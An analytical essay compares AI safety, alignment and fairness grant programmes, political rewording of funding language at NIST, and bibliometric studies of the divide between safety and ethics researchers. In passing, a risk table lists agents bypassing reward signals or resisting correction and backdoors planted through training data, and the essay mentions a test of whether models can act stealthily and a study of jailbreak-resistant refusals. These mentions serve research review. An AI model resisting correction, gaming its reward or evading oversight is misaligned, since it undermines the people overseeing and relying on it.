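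Schmidt Sciences also warns applicants against proposing a benchmark without a credible argument that it is valid. The invented test paper would need such an argument because a model's refusal rate on prepared requests may not predict well what it does with real users. The researchers would have to show that it does, and that the rate stays informative when developers train models to score well on the test.

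### What the Alignment Project counts as alignment

The British fund is for reducing risks from misaligned AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

The institute's question about design falls under Christiano's definition of alignment. Its other question covers research on containing a misaligned system, which he left out. The fund's scope is therefore wider than his definition, but much narrower than the use of "alignment" for any tuning of language models. A project that only made a chatbot's answers more helpful would address neither question.

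The UK AI Security Institute's fund, *The Alignment Project*, is open to people outside the safety community, including those who are just beginning to explore alignment and those in fields where no one has considered it. An economist who studies how to supervise employees with hidden motives could therefore apply without having published anything labelled "alignment".

A government announcement of 20 February 2026, which the grants website Granted AI reproduces, reported awards to 60 projects from eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives about £450,000 each, less than half the maximum.

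The UK AI Security Institute's name is an unreliable guide to its grants. The institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025 but launched a fund with "alignment" in its title five months later. Its *Grants* page describes the programmes as supporting research on "AI security and safety". According to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the institute also gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each under the heading of systemic safety, to protect infrastructure and services such as health care and financial markets from risks that AI may bring.

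The five proposals would fare quite differently in three of these programmes. Where the calls don't mention a topic, the table gives the most likely answer.

| Proposal | Fairness in AI | Science of Trustworthy AI | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar X-rays | Only if the aim is to protect particular groups of patients | Only if the method applies to the most advanced systems | No |
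| Defending against poisoned data | Only if the aim is to prevent bias | Possibly, since the agenda covers adversarial settings | Only if the attack would make a model attempt dangerous actions |
| Auditing a lender for bias | Yes, with a new computational method | Probably not | No |
| Preventing unintended goals | No | Yes | Yes, if the goals could lead to dangerous actions |
| The test paper's project | The dialect half | Both halves, if they explain why refusals fail in new conditions | Probably not, because the harmful aim is the user's |

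Relabelling the proposals would change few of these answers. Calling discrimination "misalignment with social values" does not turn the bank audit into research on misaligned systems. The test paper's project is more flexible, but only because it contains two results that already interest different funders. To qualify for most of these programmes, the researchers would have to change what they plan to do as well as how they describe it.

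### Who reads the proposal

If a project fits more than one programme, which one the applicants choose can affect who judges it, because the officers who recruit the reviewers may come from different fields. The four contacts for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems all came from the computing directorate. Fairness in AI had three contacts, including one from the division of behavioural and cognitive sciences.

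Suppose a team has a general method for detecting bias in a lending model while it is in use. Under the safety programme, the officers might well have chosen an expert in proving that software meets its specification, who would ask whether the team had defined bias precisely. Under the fairness programme, they could have recruited a social scientist, who would ask whether that definition suited loans. The same proposal might satisfy one reviewer and disappoint the other.

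This is plausible but unproven, because NSF removes reviewers' names before it sends applicants their reviews. Applicants to any programme may also suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, though the programme officer doesn't have to follow their wishes.

The programmes also gave their reviewers different instructions. NSF reviewers always assess a project's potential to advance knowledge and benefit society. In the safety programme they also had to assess the four required sections, so a strong idea with a weak validation plan could lose to a more modest idea with a better plan. Schmidt Sciences asks its staff and outside reviewers how well a proposal fits the research agenda, so a project near the edge of the scope may qualify but still lose marks for its topic.

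A label probably has most influence when staff make a quick first selection. Foresight's staff check proposals for fit and quality, and send only the strong ones to technical advisers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a first stage in which applicants submit an expression of interest. In the first round, the deadline was 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to announce the results a week later. Someone with a week to read many short descriptions is more likely to rely on familiar terms than a specialist reading a 15-page proposal.

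### When officials change the words

Political screening differs from formal scope because it depends on the words a proposal uses. If an official searches proposals for "bias" to find research on discrimination, the search will also flag proposals about biased statistical estimates. If only a third of the flagged proposals used the word in the intended sense, as with the papers Probasco and colleagues read, 200 of every 300 flagged proposals would be false matches. The search would also miss any project on discrimination that used other words, so applicants would have a reason to reword their proposals without changing the research.

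NIST provides the clearest case of a government removing these labels from a document for researchers. In November 2023, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited universities, companies and other organizations to help develop ways to measure AI systems. It listed 17 areas of expertise that members might contribute, including "AI Safety", "Trustworthy AI", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness". Members would sign a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST.

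According to press reports, NIST sent members a revised agreement in March 2025 that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among these areas. The next month, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. The new wording therefore probably had a political motive.

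NIST's published lists are consistent with the press reports, though they don't show when the terms disappeared. By October 2026 NIST listed 11 areas. It had dropped all four of the labels in the 2023 list, along with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), socio-technical methods and research on how people and AI work together. It had kept governance, explainability and testing, and the only new area was "security vulnerabilities".

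In May 2026 NIST also took "Safety" out of the consortium's name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the consortium had grown to about 280 members, who would have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST had removed "AI fairness" from the list of expertise, but one of the consortium's six new working groups was to study bias and the limitations of generative tools, and another was to study risks and impacts. NIST expected much of the previous work to continue.

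The 2023 notice asks consortium members to contribute expertise, data, models or facilities and does not offer to pay them, so the changed agreement is not evidence that anyone lost a grant. A fairness researcher at a member university might have found less use for their skills in the consortium, but their salary and equipment would have come from elsewhere. The two NSF programmes also don't show that grants were lost for political reasons, because their last deadlines were in August 2021 and January 2024, before Trump returned to office.

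To show that someone lost a grant because of a label, an investigator would need evidence such as a termination letter that cites the term, or a comparison of similar projects with and without it. A lower success rate for proposals containing "fairness" wouldn't be enough, because an agency could have stopped funding the topic under any name.

Evidence of rewording would have to come from the researchers' own texts. One method is to compare abstracts from teams that applied for the same kind of project before and after March 2025. If "fairness" became rarer while the planned experiments stayed the same, the teams probably changed their words deliberately. The investigator would also have to count an uncontroversial term such as "robustness" as a control, since vocabulary changes for other reasons too. Interviews could establish motives, though applicants may not want to admit rewriting a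 proposal to avoid attention.

A more recent change in wording could make such a study easier. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies don't have to revise grants already issued. NIST's October list already has "Super Intelligence Governance" where the 2023 list had "AI Governance".

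If future solicitations adopt the new term and keep the same topics, only the wording will have changed, and on a known date. Researchers could then count how many applicants switch to "super intelligence", and how soon, even though the order applies only to agencies. They could also compare the success rates of applicants who switch and those who don't. That comparison would be imperfect, because applicants who pay close attention to a funder's vocabulary may write better proposals in other ways.

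## Relations with the fairness community

A project that suited NSF's Fairness in AI programme would rarely have suited the British Alignment Project, and the two groups of researchers are often on poor terms. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a debate that repeats the same arguments on social media, at conferences and in public bets between opponents. It treats competition for funding as one cause of the dispute among others.

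Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identify two main complaints. The "distraction argument" is that talk of catastrophic risk draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The "scoping argument" is that broad social critique gives engineers little they can implement. They call the fairness side "AI ethics", as do most people who study the dispute.

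### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harm?

According to the distraction argument, work on extinction risk competes with work on present harms for limited money, talent and attention. Biased systems for lending, hiring and policing harm people now, many of them already disadvantaged, while human extinction is only a possibility. If society has to deal with extinction first, justice for these people comes later, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". The delay could be endless, because nobody will ever be able to certify that the risk of extinction has gone.

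Simple arithmetic makes the complaint stronger. Suppose a donor ranks projects by the expected number of lives saved. A project that lowers the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in a million then counts as saving 8,000 lives, so it ranks above a programme that would certainly save 1,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, yet the donor's choice depends on it. Some critics also doubt that the danger is real. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites an argument that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that the systems in use often lack.

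Safety researchers can reply that many of them think the risk is far higher than one in a million, so their case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge harm. The Hugging Face incident has also weakened the doubt about AI systems' abilities.

The complaint about money needs evidence that fairness research would otherwise have received the funds. Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have spent its grant for NSF's safety programme on audits of lending models. Attention and staff are harder to expand than funding. A government institute with a fixed number of employees has to choose its topics, as the UK institute did when it excluded bias, though the government's stated reasons were crime and national security, not extinction. The distraction argument is therefore plausible for public institutions, but nobody seems to have shown how much money fairness research has lost.

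### Does social critique give engineers anything to implement?

An engineer training a model to shortlist job applicants needs a goal the program can calculate, and "advance justice" doesn't provide one. Even "be fair" is ambiguous. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 25 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate model shortlists those 75 people. This is fair if fairness means giving every qualified applicant the same chance, but not if it means shortlisting the same share of each group. To equalize the shares, the engineer would have to reject qualified people from the first group or accept unqualified people from the second.

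Fairness researchers can answer that this example supports their side, because somebody has to choose between the two meanings, the choice affects people's lives, and the company's engineers may be the wrong people to make it. The remedy may also not involve changing the model. An employer could let rejected applicants appeal, find out why one group has fewer qualified applicants, or stop using the model.

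The fairness community produces more than critique. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list methods for detecting bias, standard documents that describe a dataset or a model, and mathematical work on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Fairness researchers use terms that are hard to turn into code, such as "justice", but safety researchers' terms, such as "what the operator wants", are about as hard.

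The complaint does apply to work that offers only criticism. A paper that explains why every available option is unjust, but doesn't compare them, is of limited help to somebody who has to decide whether to release the shortlisting model.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller suggest that these two arguments lie behind a separation between the communities, which they tried to measure. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI, FAccT and SaTML. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

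1. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831 papers.
2. A language model read the title and abstract of each and decided whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They scored each paper by dividing its safety keywords by all its keywords. A score of 1 made it "pure safety", 0 made it "pure ethics", and anything in between made it "mixed". They combined the scores of an author's papers to classify the author in the same way.

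They drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together. It included the 4,564 authors with more than one paper in the dataset.

The main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety, Dev, Eva and Femi work on fairness, and two people have a tie if they have written a paper together. The three safety researchers have all written with each other, which makes three ties. Dev has written with Eva, and Eva with Femi, which makes two more. Carla and Dev have also written together, which makes six. Five of the six ties are within a group, so homophily is 5/6, or about 83%.

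Roytburg and Miller found that the homophily of their author network was 83.1%. If the two groups were the same size and people chose co-authors without regard to group, the figure would be about 50%.

They also report figures for each group. Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with other safety researchers, and the corresponding figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%. The overall figure can be higher than both because it isn't their average. In the example, four ties involve a safety researcher and three of these stay within the group (75%), while three ties involve a fairness researcher and two of these stay within the group (67%). The tie between Carla and Dev lowers both groups' figures but counts only once among the six ties in the overall figure.

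The published figures fit this explanation. Let a be the number of ties within safety, b the number within ethics and c the number between them. The three measures are then

a / (a + c), b / (b + c) and (a + b) / (a + b + c).

Ties within the group make up 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties, so for every 100 ties between the groups there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Overall, about 491 of every 591 ties, or 83.1%, are within a group.

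### Where did the mixed authors go?

This calculation works only if everyone belongs to one of two groups, but Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, 27% as pure safety and 22% as pure ethics. They do not explain how they handled the mixed authors in the homophily figure.

The homophily calculation must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side, perhaps according to which vocabulary they used more. Every paper in the dataset contains at least one safety or ethics keyword, so if a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote one together, any keyword in it would make one of them mixed. Two pure authors from opposite groups can therefore never have a direct tie, and a network of only pure authors would have a homophily of 100%. Roytburg and Miller therefore overstate the result when they describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors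 "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

The method itself also creates some homophily, because the same papers determine both the ties and the groups. Two people who have written all their papers together will always be in the same group. The study compares its result with randomly shuffled labels, but this can't correct for the problem, because shuffling breaks the link between authors' labels and their papers. A fairer test would classify each author by the papers they wrote without that co-author.

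### What the keywords measure

The safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "AI robustness". The ethics keywords include "transparency", "social bias", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". The choice of words in the invented test paper could therefore determine how the study classifies it. It would be a pure safety paper if it discussed jailbreaking and robustness, a pure ethics paper if it discussed social bias and vulnerable populations, and mixed if it used both sets of words.

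The study identifies the communities partly by their labels, which seriously limits what it can show about whether labels keep researchers apart. If safety researchers started writing "trustworthy AI" in their abstracts, the measured separation would shrink even if none of them had found a new collaborator.

Roytburg and Miller tested their filters on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. They also produced many false matches, at rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so the language model had to check the results. On a sample of 120 papers, its decisions matched one human annotator's on 109 and the other's on 113. But this second test covered only whether a paper belonged in the dataset, not whether it belonged under safety or ethics. The language model also named a category for each paper it kept, so comparing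 those categories with the keyword scores would be an easy way to check that.

The study's results also depend on which conferences it covers. FAccT and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) contributed 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while SaTML, the only specialist venue on the safety side, contributed 112. The study excludes forums and preprint servers, where much of the community that worries about catastrophe publishes. Its "safety researchers" therefore include many people who study explainability or unusual inputs and may have no part in the dispute.

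### Distances and bridges

Two authors who have never worked together may still be connected through others. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other in a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
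| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-group pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. Roytburg and Miller take this difference as evidence of a barrier between the fields. However, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, so part of the shortfall probably comes from a thinly connected ethics network. Cross-group pairs are the least connected only at three steps, and at seven steps the gap between cross-group and within-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

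The study also examined the people who connect the two groups. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the split between the two groups. It arises because a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else, and short paths between any two groups tend to run through them.

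Roytburg and Miller call these connections extremely fragile because, they say, the connections drop much faster than in the comparison networks when the best-connected authors are removed. Their figures don't support this. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 points with labels shuffled and 59 points with ties randomly rearranged.

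There is better evidence that well-connected authors matter. Removing the 400 authors with the most co-authors from the analysis raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so those authors had a disproportionate share of the ties between the two communities.

Even with these corrections, the two vocabularies seem to belong to partly separate groups of co-authors, but it is less clear that the separation is unusual. People mostly write papers with colleagues who have similar skills, and the study doesn't compare safety and ethics with two fields that have no quarrel, such as computer vision and speech recognition. If those fields had a homophily of 90%, 83.1% would suggest fairly close ties between safety and ethics. The network also can't show whether the distraction and scoping arguments caused the separation, since different training and departments could produce the same pattern.

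### Does existential risk put researchers off?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that presenting AI safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude people who are committed to making AI safe but approach the subject differently. They argue that it may also mislead the public about the field and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

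They reviewed the published research to find out what it covers. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning that contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and finished on 1 November 2023. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. They read the remaining papers in full and kept 383.

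They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, listed here from the most common to the least:

| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails because some of its training data are mislabelled |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | The developers misunderstand what the system is required to do |
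| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot does damage while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody plants a backdoor through the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent bypasses its reward signal or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the safety work of older fields such as aviation and medicine and should welcome people with many different motives, but they do not want to discourage research on existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar position by analysing the concept of AI safety.

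The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research covers far more than extinction, though its method exaggerates this somewhat. It mostly leaves out the preprints and forums where people concerned about extinction publish, and its search term "robust" favours work on noisy data.

The review gives much weaker support to the claim that the existential framing shuts researchers out. It counted papers with a stated safety motive, so it would miss researchers who disliked the framing and stopped using the word "safe", and we can't tell from it how many there are. The number of papers rose from 2016 onwards, so the framing didn't stop the field from growing, though the field might have grown faster without it. A survey of robustness and fairness researchers could show whether they avoid the label, and why.

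The search terms also did not include "fair" or "bias", so the wider field that the review describes is mostly engineering. A researcher who studies discrimination could accept all the review's conclusions and still not find their own work in that field.

### Papers that discuss the other side

The 2026 study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh addresses the dispute more directly and includes the preprints that the other two mostly leave out. They collected 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high and excluded 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

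| | Brings the concerns together: low | Brings the concerns together: high |
|---|---|---|
| **Engages with the other field: low** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 papers |
| **Engages with the other field: high** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions, but the scores don't measure whether a paper's silence is deliberate. For example, a paper on cleaning up noisy images gets the lowest engagement score because it has no reason to mention FAccT. The 95.4% figure therefore shows that few researchers write about the other field, but it doesn't show that nearly all of them are avoiding it.

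Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side and six from the safety side. Of the 59 bridging papers, 38 came from the safety side and 21 from the ethics side. Ethics researchers are therefore more likely to attack safety research in a formal paper than safety researchers are to attack ethics research. Safety researchers may express their hostility on social media or forums such as LessWrong, which the study doesn't include.

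These classifications are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and at first agreed only moderately with the language model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for bringing concerns together. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they were convinced, so the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence on their scores.

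Work on moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, appears in about 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, but only 10% of the disengaged ones. Methods for learning human preferences show a similar pattern. This suggests that "alignment" covers both the best cooperation and the sharpest disagreement between the two communities. A bridging paper might present a model trained to follow values chosen by the public, while a confrontational one might argue that conflicting values cannot be combined into a single target.

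By contrast, none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers addressed robustness against adversaries, although 20% of the disengaged papers did. The invented test paper would be unusual because it studies an adversary and a minority dialect together. More papers like it would be useful because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, one field's safeguard can cause the harm that the other studies. They quote Weidinger and colleagues' finding that methods for reducing toxic speech made language models biased against marginalized groups. In the test paper, a stricter filter might stop the adversary but also refuse many harmless requests in the dialect. If separate teams studied these two effects, one could report a success and the other a failure without either noticing the connection.

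### Has a shared name produced shared work?

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) uses both communities' terms, "safe" and "ethical", in its name. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* lists the association's first conference for 6 and 7 February 2025 in Paris, with both AI safety and AI ethics on the agenda. The second took place at UNESCO in Paris in February 2026.

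Safety and fairness researchers have both contributed to IASEAI's 2026 proceedings, published in July. The 58 items include a test of whether advanced models can act stealthily, a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early, a study of fairness in recommendation systems and a comparison of AI companies' environmental promises with their actual impact. But these papers cover different subjects. If the participants shared the venue but talked past one another, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call this compartmentalized coexistence.

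In the published version of their co-authorship study, which is in the same proceedings, Roytburg and Miller praise the conference but say that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes one panel on AI, human values and social norms at the 2026 meeting. The panel's presentations included an index of human rights and another of democratic values, both closer to ethics than to safety.

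AIMII, a workshop at the same meeting, came closer to a shared subject by inviting work on AI, manipulation and information integrity. In the co-authorship study, "strategic manipulation" is a safety keyword and "misinformation" is an ethics keyword, but someone who studies how a chatbot misleads voters has to cover both topics. Other organizers have only listed safety and fairness topics together. The Conference on Society-Centered AI's *Call for Research Abstracts & Art*, for a 2026 event, has separate entries for safety and robustness, for alignment, and for fairness and bias, much like the conference categories that group safety with fairness.

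Fairness and safety researchers have also come to study some of the same topics without adopting a common name. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, papers on jailbreaks and poisoned data now appear at FAccT and AIES, neither of which has "safety" in its name. The spread of chatbots may be enough to explain this, since anyone who studies how companies use AI now has to study systems that people try to jailbreak.

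Beyond a change of name, Roytburg and Miller propose workshops and tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, review panels with members from both sides, and benchmarks that a model can pass only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. The benchmark proposal is close to the test paper's experiment, and a mixed panel would require that paper to address both communities' concerns.

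The two fields may also benefit from staying partly separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour working on shared problems but accept that forcing the communities together could dilute different approaches that are each worth pursuing. Requiring co-authorship across the fields might produce many papers in which a social scientist writes the introduction and an engineer does the rest.

An investigator could use the first IASEAI conference to test whether meeting under a shared name leads safety and fairness researchers to work together. People could attend only by invitation, after submitting a statement of interest or a proposed talk or poster. With the organizers' records, the investigator could compare applicants who narrowly received an invitation with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group later wrote a paper with someone from the other community. If clearly more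 of the invited group did so, the meeting probably helped. To find out whether the name helped, the organizers would have to advertise the same event to different researchers under different names.
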